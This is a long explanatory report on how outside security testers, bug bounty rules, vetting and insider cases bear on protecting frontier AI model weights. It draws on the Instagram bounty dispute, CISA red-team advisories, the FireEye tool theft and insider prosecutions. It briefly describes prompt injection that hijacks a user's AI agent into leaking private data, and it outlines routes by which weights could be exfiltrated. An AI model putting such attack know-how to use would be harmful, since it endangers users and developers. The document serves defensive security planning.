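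A file on the server also contained a pair of keys to Instagram's storage at Amazon. Wineberg could use them to list 82 storage areas but open only one. That one held a second pair of keys, which opened all 82, and he downloaded the contents of several. The downloads included Instagram's source code, the private keys used to prove that a website is really instagram.com, and the keys used to sign its phone apps. His third report reached Facebook by 1 December. That day Alex Stamos, Facebook's security chief, called the chief executive of Synack.

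Stamos argued that the downloads had proved nothing. In a statement quoted in Sophos' *Facebook spars with researcher who says he found Instagram's million dollar bug* (2015), he wrote that it was "expected behavior" for storage keys to open storage, and that taking the data was "not useful in understanding and addressing the core issue". He told Synack that he could not let Wineberg set a precedent for taking unnecessary amounts of data and calling it research. Facebook also accused Wineberg of withholding flaws he had found.

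Wineberg maintained that he had followed the programme's terms closely. In the passage quoted in SecurityWeek's *Facebook, Researcher Quarrel Over Instagram Hack*, Facebook asked researchers to make "a good faith effort to avoid privacy violations" and to avoid destroying data or disrupting the service. The passage set no explicit limit on copying the company's own data. Wineberg also said he had asked Facebook whether he should try to move further into its network, and that Facebook closed off the server without answering.

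The two sides also disagreed about the call to Synack. According to Wineberg, Stamos said he did not want to involve Facebook's lawyers and was not sure whether he needed to go to the police. Wineberg said Stamos also wanted him to delete the data and keep the findings private. Stamos denied threatening legal action against Synack or asking it to fire Wineberg. He said he had called because he believed Wineberg was working for Synack. Engadget's *Facebook accuses bug hunter of unethical behavior* (2015) quotes him as saying, among other reasons, that Wineberg had written to Facebook from a Synack email address. Facebook said it had never forbidden Wineberg to publish his findings and had asked only that he not reveal the private information.

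Stamos's argument is stronger for the downloads than for the use of the keys. The first pair of keys opened only one of 82 storage areas, so Facebook might have thought the leak was small if Wineberg had stopped there. He had to look inside that area to discover that it led to all the others. Once he had the second pair, he could have shown how serious the problem was with a list of file names and did not need to download the files. Facebook could have avoided much of the dispute by answering his question about going further, and Stamos conceded that the company had not dealt with the reports quickly enough. In a commissioned test, Wineberg could have asked the control group.

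Wineberg said he had deleted the data at Facebook's request, but neither side mentioned anyone checking this. Facebook said it had no evidence that Wineberg or anyone else had accessed user data. Yet it had earlier told him that his submission violated its expectations about user privacy, and the storage areas included images uploaded by users. Wineberg said the storage lacked access monitoring. If he was right, Facebook's lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because the company may have been unable to see who had opened which files.

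Facebook could make the copied keys useless by replacing them, and it said it had done so. It could not disable the copied source code this way, and a developer could not disable copied weights. If one of those 82 storage areas had held a frontier model, the developer would have had to rely on Wineberg's word that he had deleted it, and on the security of his computer until he did.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of outside researchers

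Facebook promised clearer rules after the dispute. Anthropic's bug bounty terms of 7 May 2026 are much more explicit than the passage Wineberg relied on. Researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as "minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists, and they must avoid opening any data it exposes. If they see data by accident, they must mention it in their report. They may not "exfiltrate, download, or otherwise retain any data" they collect, a rule that Wineberg's downloads would clearly have broken.

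The terms do not mention model weights, so the general rules for data apply to them. Those rules imply that a researcher who reaches the weights should stop, but include no emergency procedure. The researcher would describe the access in an ordinary report, which Anthropic promises to acknowledge within three business days. A thief who found the same route might copy the weights within hours. The terms also don't explain what to do after downloading something by mistake, such as whom to call or how to confirm its deletion.

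Researchers may find it hard to judge how much proof is enough. Anthropic asks for a working demonstration that its staff can reproduce, and allows researchers to combine several flaws in one report if needed to show the impact. Someone in Wineberg's position might worry that a report on only the first pair of keys would look minor. A developer could resolve this by promising to investigate what a reported key opens and to base the reward on what it finds. The researcher would then have no financial reason to try the key.

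Anthropic can check some of what researchers tell it. Researchers must create their accounts with an email address from HackerOne, the company that hosts the bounty programme, and attach their HackerOne user name to their requests. Anthropic can then search its logs for those requests and compare them with the researcher's report. A dishonest researcher could send other requests without the name, and this search would not find them.

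Anthropic also promises not to take legal action over research that it judges, at its sole discretion, to be a good-faith effort to follow its policy. This protects careful researchers, but it may discourage someone who accidentally accessed too much from reporting it, because the company that receives the report also decides whether the promise still applies. An explicit promise to protect anyone who immediately stops and reports an accidental download would make reporting safer.

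In its general disclosure policy, OpenAI asks people to report security incidents immediately, in encrypted form and without conditions. The detailed rules are on a separate bug bounty page.

On 25 March, OpenAI (2026) launched a second bounty programme, for safety problems and misuse. It accepts reports of flaws that expose the company's proprietary information, which seems to include weights, although OpenAI does not name them in the announcement. Flaws that let users exceed their permissions go to the older security programme. The announcement contains no rule on what researchers may keep.

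The new programme requires researchers to show that one type of attack works at least half the time. In this type, text written by an outsider takes control of a user's AI agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's private information. Researchers testing for leaks must therefore cause them repeatedly. They can do so safely by using their own accounts and invented data, as Wiz planned to do at Replicate with its second account.

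Under its terms, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to tell nobody about a flaw until it has given written confirmation, which gives the company time to fix the flaw. If a researcher who followed the terms found a way to access Claude's weights, the public would not hear about it from that researcher until Anthropic agreed.

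## Incident reports: what testers left behind, and thefts from testers themselves

Wiz's researchers and Wes Wineberg reached private files themselves. A test can also help other people reach such files, if the testers leave a way in or a thief steals their tools and notes. The best-documented cases of this come from outside AI.

### A web shell from an earlier assessment

On 21 November 2024, CISA published its account of a three-month test of an infrastructure operator. The red team got in through something an earlier tester had apparently left behind.

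The team started with no inside knowledge. It sent tailored emails to 13 employees, one of whom ran two malicious files. A security product unknown to the team stopped both files and raised an alert, which the defenders never read. The team then searched the operator's internet-facing machines and found a web server running old, unpatched software. The server already held a web shell, a small program that lets an outsider run commands on it through the web. The team used the web shell to install its own remote-control software and immediately told the control group.

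| When | Red team | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Used the web shell and reported it | Took the website offline but left its server running |
| Within a week of entry | Spread to several Linux servers and set up lasting access on four | Began searching for intruders |
| A week after taking the site down | Continued through the network | Declared an incident, having linked the shell to a break-in on the internal network |
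| About two weeks after entry | Took over a domain controller, which manages Windows accounts and computers | Missed the takeover |
| The following weeks | Rebuilt lost access and reached some sensitive business systems | Cut off much of the team's access, then agreed only to watch |

The defenders did best on the operator's Linux machines. They used records of network traffic to follow the red team between servers, and found a back door in a login script. They also noticed someone using an administrator's key at odd times and for unusually long sessions. The red team had found that key on a server that managed other machines, and had used it to reach six sensitive systems. The control group told the defenders that the activity was the red team's. In a real attack, according to CISA, the defenders would have had to shut that server down, taking hundreds of systems offline.

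On the Windows machines, the defenders missed forged login tickets and the theft of administrators' credentials. The machines in one older part of the network had no monitoring software, and the team kept its access there undetected throughout the test. The defenders had also begun their search only after CISA officially told them about the shell, a warning they would not have received from a criminal who found it.

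Nobody has firmly established who left the shell. In its summary, CISA attributes it to "a third party's previous security assessment". In its detailed account, CISA reports only that the control group believed the shell was "likely leftover" from the operator's programme for letting outsiders report flaws. CISA does not name anyone who admitted to leaving it, so a criminal may have put it there. The case is strong evidence that a forgotten shell can let an intruder in, but weaker evidence that a tester forgot this one.

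The shell stayed on the server because the defenders did not know it existed. They knew that a participant in the programme had exploited the outdated software, but CISA found that they had no effective process for checking whether they had fixed the flaw. With a list of every file the participant had added, they would have known what to delete. They might also have found the shell by searching the server thoroughly after the break-in.

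CISA's team could probably have got in without the older web shell. The flaw was still unpatched, and the team used a publicly available exploit to plant its own web shell. The older shell would have mattered more if the operator had patched the flaw, because a patch doesn't remove programs that intruders have already installed.

The team took over the domain but never found a path to the internal network that held the operator's industrial equipment. Model weights on a network separated in the same way would be much harder to reach from a forgotten shell on a public website. But if ordinary administrator accounts can open the weights, an intruder might need only the two weeks that CISA's team took.

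### Checking that testers have removed everything

Another CISA test shows how hard it can be for defenders to find testers' tools on their own. In 2023 CISA tested a large federal agency by imitating a hostile state's hackers. After about five months, the team told the agency's security centre about the intrusion, which the centre did not appear to be investigating. The team had used more than seven kinds of remote-control program. After the defenders found one, they wrote a detection rule that uncovered several similar copies but none of the team's six other control systems.

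The testers had also changed the dates on files, which misled defenders about when the break-in had happened. The agency kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, so records of the first weeks were probably gone by the time the testers came forward. The testers had added exceptions to a server's firewall and later removed them, and the agency's monitoring missed both changes. If the testers had forgotten to remove an exception, the monitoring would not have revealed it.

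CISA's team left system logs intact to help the defenders investigate. A control group in this position would still need the testers' list of changes. The agency it tested later rebuilt whole clusters of servers from scratch because they had too many faults to repair. This would also have removed any tools the testers had failed to remove from those machines.

An incomplete list is especially dangerous when real attackers are using the same way in, because defenders who find a strange program need to know at once whether it belongs to the testers. The team promptly reported the unpatched server it had entered through, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch. By about then, code for exploiting the flaw had appeared in a popular public toolkit. CISA also found that an unknown third party had exploited the flaw, though it does not say whether this happened at the agency.

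### Practice targets left on the internet

Security staff install web applications with deliberate flaws, such as DVWA (Damn Vulnerable Web Application), to practise attacks or demonstrate products, and sometimes forget about them. Such an application is safe only if outsiders can't reach it or the machine it runs on gives access to nothing valuable.

In January 2026 the security-testing company Pentera published a study of practice applications that anyone could reach from the internet. The study began when researcher Noam Yaffe found one while assessing a client's cloud systems. He broke into it and discovered that the machine running it had administrator rights in the client's cloud account.

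To find others, Yaffe chose ten widely used practice applications with flaws that let an attacker run commands. He recorded the icons, page titles and other features that identify each one, then searched for them on Shodan and Censys, two search engines for machines on the internet, and got more than 10,000 results. After checking which applications were working and removing duplicates and decoys, he had 1,926 applications on 1,626 servers left.

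Of these servers, Yaffe tested the 974 in the clouds run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not the other 652. He wrote a program that broke into the applications there and collected any cloud credentials it could find. It obtained 109 distinct sets, roughly one for every nine servers tested, and some gave administrator control of a cloud account. In several cases Yaffe also found private source code, real user data and working keys for other services.

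Attackers had already left files on about a fifth of the 616 copies of DVWA, including a cryptocurrency miner, a web shell, and a script that restored itself if deleted. More than half of the copies, 334, still accepted the default user name and password.

Pentera sells security testing, so it benefits when companies worry about forgotten weaknesses, and some of its wording goes further than its data. Its press release (Pentera, 2026) applied the one-fifth figure to all the exposed environments, although the study gives it only for DVWA. The study also calls the 974 cloud servers "enterprise-owned". An earlier version, EVA Information Security's *When the Lab Door Stays Open* (2025), said only that they ran on the three large clouds, where individuals can also rent machines. Pentera (2025) announced that it had bought EVA in November, between the two versions. Both versions acknowledge that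 many results gave no obvious clue to the owner. The earlier one counted 94 sets of credentials.

Pentera names three large technology companies among the owners, and all three fixed the problem. At Cloudflare, the practice machine's account could read hundreds of storage areas, though Pentera says it opened none of them. At Palo Alto Networks, Yaffe gained full control of a cloud account, but the company told him it was an isolated training account with no sensitive data. If so, the mistake was serious but fairly harmless because the account was isolated. Pentera could not confirm that real attackers had left files at any of the companies it named.

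An AI developer can protect itself in the same way by keeping practice machines in a cloud account with no permission to read weights or the credentials that give access to them. This isolation would still work if everyone forgot about the machines.

Yaffe's search was also a large uninvited test. His program broke into machines, many of them before he knew who owned them, and collected working credentials. Pentera says it informed the organisations it knew to be vulnerable, but it doesn't say whether the owners had given permission or what happened to the credentials. Anyone who stole the credentials from Pentera before they expired or the owners replaced them could have used them to enter many organisations' systems.

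### The theft of FireEye's tools

In 2020 hackers broke into FireEye, an American company that tested customers' defences and investigated break-ins. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that the company noticed after an alert in late November showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. People often do this when they buy a new phone, but FireEye checked and found that the employee had not registered the second one.

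More than 100 staff worked on the investigation almost around the clock and eventually found malicious code in updates to software from SolarWinds, a supplier. The same code had led to break-ins at dozens of other organisations, which did not know until someone told them. The theft is therefore poor evidence that testing firms protect themselves worse than other companies. Fortune (2020) reported that investigators suspected hackers closely aligned with the Russian government.

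The intruders stole tools that FireEye's red team used to test customers' security. According to FireEye (2020), the team had built its collection over more than 15 years. The tools ranged from simple scripts for scouting a network to complete systems for controlling an attack. Many were already public, and none exploited a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

The intruders looked for customer information, but FireEye found no evidence that they had taken any, MeriTalk reported. They were mainly interested in certain government customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and FireEye reported no data loss from the systems it used for investigations and consulting.

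On 8 December FireEye announced the theft and released hundreds of countermeasures, including rules that common security products could use to recognise the stolen tools. It also listed the known software flaws that organisations should fix to make the tools less effective. The number of countermeasures later passed 500. When CISA published *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020), it had received no reports of malicious use, and Mandia had still seen none in late February 2021. Skilled attackers might still have used the tools undetected by altering them.

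The tools may also have had limited value for such capable thieves. In *FireEye Hacked*, Schneier (2020) relays the view that they were probably less useful than tools stolen earlier from the US National Security Agency, because FireEye had based its tools largely on malware it had already seen in attacks.

FireEye could help other organisations defend themselves because its stolen tools exploited weaknesses that many of them shared. A stolen report on one AI developer's network is harder to counter, because publishing the attack route it describes would help other thieves.

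A testing firm is an attractive target because it may hold records of many clients' weaknesses. Each client may also be exposed to attackers who are after the others. FireEye's intruders were looking for information about government customers, and similar intruders could find an AI developer's report while searching a testing firm's files. The developer can reduce this risk by having testers write and store their records on the developer's machines. If the firm must keep records, it can store each client's files separately, under different credentials.

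### Flaws in the servers that control an attack

A red team's control server sends commands to its programs on hacked machines and stores the files, passwords and screenshots that those programs send back. Include Security's *Vulnerabilities in Open Source C2 Frameworks* (2024) reports serious flaws in five of six free software packages for running such servers.

| Package | Who could exploit the flaw | Response by September 2024 |
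|---|---|---|
| Sliver | Anyone with a team member's account | Fixed before the stable release |
| Havoc | Anyone with a team member's account; a second flaw let outside services bypass the password check | First flaw still open in the main version; second fixed |
| Covenant | Anyone with an ordinary user's account | Developer planned a fix when work resumed |
| Ninja | Anyone who could pose as a hacked machine | No reply |
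| SHAD0W | Anyone who could pose as a hacked machine | No reply |

A quick review of the sixth package, Mythic, found no obvious flaws. The researcher had to turn to less popular packages to find flaws that let someone without an account take over the server, so those flaws may not be typical of the software that professional teams use. CISA's team used Sliver and Mythic, among other packages, against the infrastructure operator. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-41111 Detail*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, the problem in Sliver affected a pre-release version. There is no sign that CISA used that version.

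Flaws that only account holders can exploit can still defeat limits on what each team member may see. Suppose only two testers may see the passwords that lead to a developer's weights. A colleague with an ordinary account, or a thief who stole that colleague's password, could use such a flaw to read everything on the control server, including those passwords.

The login protections on CISA's control servers would keep most outsiders from logging in as testers. But a control server also has to accept messages from hacked machines, and an intruder on one of those machines could send it harmful data. Include Security also describes a weakness that lets an outsider impersonate the control server and send commands to the testers' programs inside the developer's network. Closing the testers' employee accounts would not stop this if the programs were still running, so the control group also needs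 a way to disconnect the programs.

Testers' software can also malfunction. In the test of the federal agency, a bug in one of CISA's programs caused eight gigabytes of continuous network traffic in one afternoon. The agency's tools did not flag the traffic as unusual. If testers at an AI developer are allowed to exceed the normal limits on outgoing data, the control group should set a separate limit for them, so that an error doesn't go unnoticed.

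### Why these cases give no rate

The public cases show that a testing firm can lose its tools and that forgotten software can let outsiders in. They can't show how often either happens, because nobody publishes a count of all security tests, or of the tests that leave tools behind or lead to stolen records.

Very different rates of leaving tools behind could produce almost the same public record. Suppose, for illustration, that organisations run 20,000 tests and one in 100 leaves a tool behind. If someone later finds one in ten of those 200 tools, and one in 20 of those discoveries becomes public, the public hears of one case. If instead only one test in 10,000 leaves a tool behind, but every case becomes public, the public hears of two cases, even though the true rate is 100 times lower.

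The cases that become public are not a random sample. CISA writes its advisories with the organisations it tests, and has reason to choose tests that other defenders can learn from. Companies may have reasons to keep quiet. Fortune reported that FireEye's shares closed at $15.52 on the day it announced the theft, then fell as low as $14.00 in extended trading. Mandia told Congress that organisations are reluctant to share information about breaches because they fear lawsuits and losses to shareholders.

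Pentera's data can be used to calculate rates, but only among practice applications that were already open to the internet. The data can't show what share of all practice applications are exposed, or how many professional tests end with a forgotten tool.

AI developers could collect better figures by searching for leftovers at every retest and pooling the numbers of tests and leftovers, without naming the systems. The count of leftovers would still be a minimum, because a search as limited as the federal agency's would miss some of the tools.

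## Criminal cases against security professionals, and what vetting can catch

Outsiders stole FireEye's tools, but a security firm's own staff can do similar harm because they have access to unpublished flaws, working attack tools and clients' secrets. Since 2022, one such employee has lost a job for misusing clients' reports, and US courts have sent four others to prison. None of them worked on a test of an AI developer, but a red team on such a test would hold much the same material.

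### The HackerOne employee

HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes for many companies, including Anthropic. In April 2022 it gave a new employee, whose job was to sort reports of security flaws in its customers' systems, access to those reports. Under the name "rzlr", the employee privately contacted seven customers and presented other people's discoveries from some of the reports as new, hoping the customers would pay for the same flaws twice.

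On 22 June a customer complained to HackerOne about an intimidating message describing a flaw that HackerOne already had on file. The customer doubted that this was a coincidence, although researchers often find the same flaw independently. According to The Stack (2022), HackerOne identified an employee as the likely culprit within 11 hours of hearing the details. It cut off the employee's access, which had lasted about 11 weeks, on 23 June and fired the employee a week later. HackerOne did not publish the person's name, and said it would decide with its lawyers whether to refer the case for prosecution.

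An earlier clue came on 9 May, when someone using the same name reported a flaw to Sage, a software company, which asked for the report to go through HackerOne. The report duplicated another researcher's, so Sage paid nothing. Duplicates are common, and apparently nobody saw this one as a warning.

TechTarget's *HackerOne incident raises concerns for insider threats* quotes HackerOne's admission that its "background, criminal, and reference check processes did not screen out the threat actor". Co-founder Alex Rice also rejected a suggestion that too many staff could see the reports, because this employee needed them for everyday work. HackerOne could still monitor how staff used their access. It credited its logs for the quick investigation and planned software to flag unusual access to reports, according to its own account, quoted in Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled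 Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor* (2022).

This kind of abuse was relatively easy to discover because the employee had to contact the victims to get paid. Alon Schindel of Wiz pointed out that the employee could instead have sold the reports to attackers. If a report described how to reach a developer's weights, the developer might not learn of the sale until an attacker had done so.

### The BlackCat attacks

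Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many gangs also steal data and threaten to publish it. The developers of BlackCat, a ransomware program, let partners use it in return for a share of the ransoms.

Three of those partners worked for companies that helped ransomware victims. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at Sygnia, while Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino negotiated with ransomware gangs for DigitalMint's clients. The October 2025 indictment of Goldberg and Martin, reproduced in Frank on Fraud's *Ransomware's Inside Job* (2025), lists five attacks between May and November 2023. The victims included a doctor's office and a drone manufacturer, and the stated demands ranged from $300,000 to $10 million.

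The indictment records only one payment, about $1.27 million from a medical device company in Tampa. The Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* says that BlackCat's administrators took 20% and the three men divided the rest. If they split it equally, each received about $340,000.

Prosecutors said Goldberg's role was to find weaknesses and get into victims' networks, while Martin's was to choose victims, take their data and lock their systems. A red team does the same work with permission, except for locking systems. Goldberg told FBI agents that he joined the scheme to get out of debt, according to court records reported by longform.social.

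Starting in April 2023, Martino also told BlackCat's attackers how five of his employer's clients planned to negotiate and how much their insurance would cover, and the attackers paid him for it, according to the Department of Justice. The Insurer's *DigitalMint negotiator charged with running BlackCat attacks* reports that prosecutors also alleged he had helped plan the attacks on those five clients.

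All three men pleaded guilty. In spring 2026 a judge sentenced Goldberg and Martin to four years each. Martino was sentenced in July to 70 months, and the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* reports that officials had seized $10 million of his assets. The department's sentencing announcements do not explain how investigators first identified the men. The indictment came almost two and a half years after the first of the five attacks.

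### The sale of Trenchant's exploits

Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris, finds unknown flaws in software and writes exploits, programs that use those flaws to break in. It sells the exploits to the US government and close allies. Peter Williams, an Australian who became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024, secretly sold eight of its exploit components to a Russian broker that openly sells to the Russian government.

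Williams approached the broker in April 2022 under a false name and was still selling in the summer of 2025. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, which draws on court papers, describes how he took the exploits. Trenchant kept them on a network with no internet connection. Williams had "super user" access, which let him see everything on it, including the logs. He copied the exploits onto a phone or an external drive and carried them out.

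In October 2024 the FBI warned Trenchant that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker. The company started an internal investigation and had Williams supervise the investigator. Trenchant then fired one of Williams's subordinates, and according to prosecutors Williams stood by while the man took the blame. Williams sold another exploit in June 2025, knowing that the FBI was also investigating.

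FBI agents interviewed Williams in July 2025 and asked how someone could have stolen the code. He described the method he had used. At a second interview in August, the agents showed him receipts for his cryptocurrency payments and copies of his contracts with the broker, and he confessed.

He pleaded guilty in October 2025. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. A later judgment ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and its parent company, on top of an earlier $1.3 million. According to Zero Day, prosecutors had asked for $35 million.

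Williams's lawyer argued that the exploits were commercial products, not classified government tools, and that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that the broker would resell them to a government. Even if that is right, Williams had no control over who used the exploits after the sale. He kept selling after he learned that another broker, in South Korea, was offering some of the same code.

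The case is relevant to plans, such as those Anthropic has announced, to keep model weights on isolated networks. A terabyte of weights fits on a drive smaller than a phone, and limits on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying that drive out of the building. A developer therefore also needs to block unauthorised drives and keep the logs where even administrators with the highest privileges can't alter them. If something leaks, someone who had no access to it should run the investigation.

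### What vetting consists of

An employer usually starts by checking a candidate's identity, criminal record and previous jobs. The criminal check depends on the identity check, because a search on a stolen identity shows the victim's record instead of the candidate's. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images.

Even a security company can vet a candidate and still hire the wrong person. KnowBe4's *Incident Report Summary* (2024) describes how the company, which trains other companies' staff to recognise attacks, hired a software engineer after interviews, background checks and references. The new employee's computer began loading malicious software as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4 says the person gained no illegal access and took no data.

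References show what former employers or clients thought of a candidate, so someone who secretly betrayed a client may still get a good reference from that client. Professional certificates are evidence of skill, which a dishonest tester can also have.

A government security clearance requires a much deeper investigation. Gekker and colleagues write that American investigators look at a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug and alcohol use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media. They may also require a polygraph test, a disputed method of lie detection. The main aim is to find people whom a criminal or foreign state could bribe, blackmail or recruit. False answers can have legal consequences beyond losing the job.

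All these checks describe someone's past. Monitoring after hiring can reveal later changes, such as new debts, unexplained wealth or unusual use of sensitive files. Some of this monitoring requires information about employees' private lives that a company may have no legal right to collect.

### Which checks could have worked

These judgements rest on the public accounts, which don't describe every check the employers ran.

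| Person | Check that might have raised a concern | Limit or monitoring that might have worked |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne employee | None of the checks HackerOne reported using | Alerts for reports opened without a work reason |
| Goldberg | A financial check, if the debts already existed | None at his employer for the attacks in the indictment |
| Martin | None evident from the public accounts | None at his employer for the attacks in the indictment |
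| Martino | A later financial review | Keeping clients' insurance limits from their negotiator |
| Williams | A later financial review | Blocked drives, and logs under someone else's control |

The indictment does not describe Goldberg or Martin using access from their jobs to get into the five victims' systems, so tighter controls at Sygnia and DigitalMint would probably not have prevented those attacks. DigitalMint hired Martin after the conspiracy had begun, according to the Department of Justice, but a criminal check could not have revealed an offence the police did not yet know about.

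Goldberg's debts are the best example of something a deeper check might have found, though a financial check could have found them only if he already had them at the time. Many honest people also have debts, so finding his would have been a reason to ask questions, not proof of anything.

Williams would probably have passed almost any check at hiring. He had worked for Australia's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, which presumably vetted him. In 2016, six years before the first sale, he joined one of the firms that became Trenchant. During the years of the thefts he earned more than $2.25 million from his job and spent about $1.3 million, nearly 60% of his pay before tax, on luxuries. A reviewer who saw both figures might have asked where the money came from, but an expensive car alone would have given little reason to question such a well-paid executive.

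Martino's wealth should have been easier to spot, since $10 million in assets is a lot for a negotiator. But a financial review could have caught him only after the attackers had paid him. Keeping the clients' insurance limits from him could have reduced the damage from the start, though a negotiator may sometimes need to know how much the client can pay.

### British and European requirements for testers

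Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs CHECK, a scheme that approves companies to test government systems and other important networks. *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* (Cradduck, 2025), from a testing firm, says the scheme is mandatory for public-sector systems that hold classified data and open to anyone else who wants the same standard.

CHECK vets testers for both skill and trustworthiness. Under NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), testers now qualify through professional titles from the UK Cyber Security Council instead of a list of approved exams. They must also hold a current technical certificate, and CREST, an industry body that certifies testers, says its own certificates count. The Cyber Scheme (2025), an examining body, says all CHECK testers must hold a government security clearance because the work is sensitive.

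The Cyber Scheme also requires the company to have Cyber Essentials Plus certification for every system on which it stores or processes customers' data. This helps protect against outside thieves but would do little to stop an employee with legitimate access. The company must also supply two recent penetration test reports written by a proposed team leader. An AI developer should make sure that the company does not submit a report on the developer's network, or that the testers first remove anything that could help a thief.

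The NCSC also reviews reports from CHECK tests and uses anonymised findings to identify national risks, according to Cradduck. An outside review can catch poor work by a testing company, but it also lets one more organisation see how the testers got in.

The EU's financial-sector law, DORA, requires some banks and other financial companies to undergo tests that imitate real attackers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules, including how testers must handle data and clean up. External testers must provide at least five references from earlier penetration tests or red-team exercises (Springlex, 2025). The separate team that studies likely attackers and designs the scenarios must include a manager with at least five years' experience in that field.

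Five references are good evidence that a firm can do the work, but weaker evidence that nobody on the team has misused what they learned, since the clients may not know about it. The rule also makes it harder for new firms to enter the market. Few firms are likely to have five references from security tests of AI developers, so a developer would probably have to accept references from banks or government bodies, whose systems differ from a cluster that trains models.

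CHECK's clearance requirement would have had the best chance of revealing Goldberg's debts. It would probably not have stopped Williams, who came from an intelligence agency. HackerOne had already checked its employee's references, so requiring more references might have made no difference.

### Proposals for AI developers

Gekker and colleagues propose adapting government clearances for AI companies' employees and contractors, which would include outside testers. The government could extend its existing clearances to people in sensitive AI roles, or investigators could run selected parts of the process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance. The second option would suit a tester who needs access to a company's weights but not to government secrets.

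The proposal also includes repeat checks, at intervals and whenever someone gains significantly more access. A tester who moves from attacking a public website to attacking the servers that hold the weights would need a new check. Even staff with the highest clearance could see only what their work required. This rule matters most for someone like Williams, whose seniority gave him access to everything.

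The government would still need legal authority to investigate people who don't handle classified information, and clear criteria for which companies the rules cover. According to the paper, overly strict vetting can slow research and drive away talented people.

The experts consulted for the paper ranked better background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. The paper's main evidence for the threat is stronger for employees than for testers. The paper cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit, but no similar case involving an outside tester.

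In their disclosure, the three authors from Irregular give examples of recommendations that could expand the company's market, such as specifications for red-teaming and protocols for auditing AI companies. Background checks are not among the examples. Strict vetting could still help an established testing firm, because a competitor might have to wait months for its staff to get clearances. Developers or governments should therefore decide who qualifies, rather than firms that have already qualified.

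### The cost of a small pool

A developer that wants to know whether a top state attacker could steal its weights needs testers with comparable skills. Few people have those skills, and many who do learned them at intelligence agencies or companies such as Trenchant. Each additional vetting check also rules out some honest candidates.

The effect is large because dishonest testers are presumably rare. Suppose five of 1,000 applicants would abuse their access, and a financial check flags four of them along with one in ten of the honest applicants. Rejecting everyone flagged would remove four dishonest applicants and about 100 honest ones. If the developer investigates the people flagged and rejects only those with a real problem, it loses far fewer honest applicants, but a developer in a hurry to test a new model may not want to wait for the investigations.

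Nationality rules can shrink the pool further. A requirement for American citizenship would have excluded Williams, an Australian working in Washington. But it would also exclude honest Australians, and it would have admitted Goldberg, Martin and Martino, who were all American.

Limits on access, such as accepting hashes as proof, let developers hire skilled people who can't get a clearance. A dishonest tester would still know the route to the weights, but the developer can close it. The developer can also prevent testers from connecting their own drives. These measures take time, and a real attacker would not face them, but they restrict every tester, including those whom vetting has misjudged.

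### Testers who work for competing developers

Irregular's clients include governments and several leading AI developers. Other outside assessors also work across the industry. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models in two years. Most such work involves examining how models behave rather than breaking into the companies, but it can also require sensitive access.

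A firm with several clients can recognise a weakness at one developer because it has seen the same weakness at another. That experience makes the firm a better tester but also gives it knowledge that the developers would not share with each other. The firm may reveal some of this knowledge unintentionally. If its testers try an unusual route at a second developer because it worked at the first, the second developer can guess something about its competitor's defences.

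Sharing testers among developers also changes how the risk of betrayal is distributed. Suppose each tester has a 0.5% chance of misusing access, independently of the others, and three developers each need a team of six. With three separate teams, the chance that at least one developer has a dishonest tester is about 8.6%. If one team works for all three, the chance falls to about 3%, but a dishonest tester could harm all three developers. The average number of developers exposed is the same in both cases. For society, the shared team may be worse, because one person could sell the weights of three leading models.

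Developers could require a tester to wait a year before working for a competitor. But if only 30 people had both the skills and the clearance, they could form just five teams of six, and a sixth developer would have no team that year. A less restrictive rule would let a firm serve competitors if it used different people and kept separate records for each. The firm's managers could still see every team's work, as Williams could at Trenchant, unless the rule covered them too.

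Testing firms also have a commercial conflict of interest. A firm depends on repeat business, so it may hesitate to tell an important client that the client's security is poor. It may also gain from exaggerating a problem that it would be paid to investigate further. A developer's security managers have their own reasons to prefer a mild report. The developer can reduce the firm's incentive to misreport by agreeing on the fee and the standard of success before the test, and by having someone other than the firm decide whether a repair has worked.

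Hurel and colleagues propose common levels of access for outside evaluators. Each level would have matching security measures, and the developer, the evaluator or both would be responsible for each measure. Google funded the project, and Omer Nevo, one of Irregular's founders, was among the experts thanked in the paper. Developers and evaluators both know useful things about what such rules require, but both also have an interest in how strict the rules are. Developers may favour rules that give outsiders little access, and evaluators may favour rules that their own firms already meet.

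## Written rules on captured data, clean-up and destruction of evidence

A developer has to tell even carefully vetted testers what they may copy, where to keep it and when to delete it. Government bodies and the payment card industry have written such rules for their own tests, and an AI developer can borrow from those rules.

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US standards agency NIST, gives general advice that later rules build on. The European Commission's 2025 regulation on testing banks and other financial companies closely follows TIBER-EU, an older European framework. GovRAMP's *Penetration Testing Requirements Guide* (2026) is for companies that want to sell cloud services to US state and local governments. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) explains how to test systems that handle payment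 cards, which must meet the PCI DSS standard. An AI developer that takes card payments must also meet PCI DSS, but normally only for its payment systems.

| Text | What testers may copy | Where it stays | Who removes tools | When data must go | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
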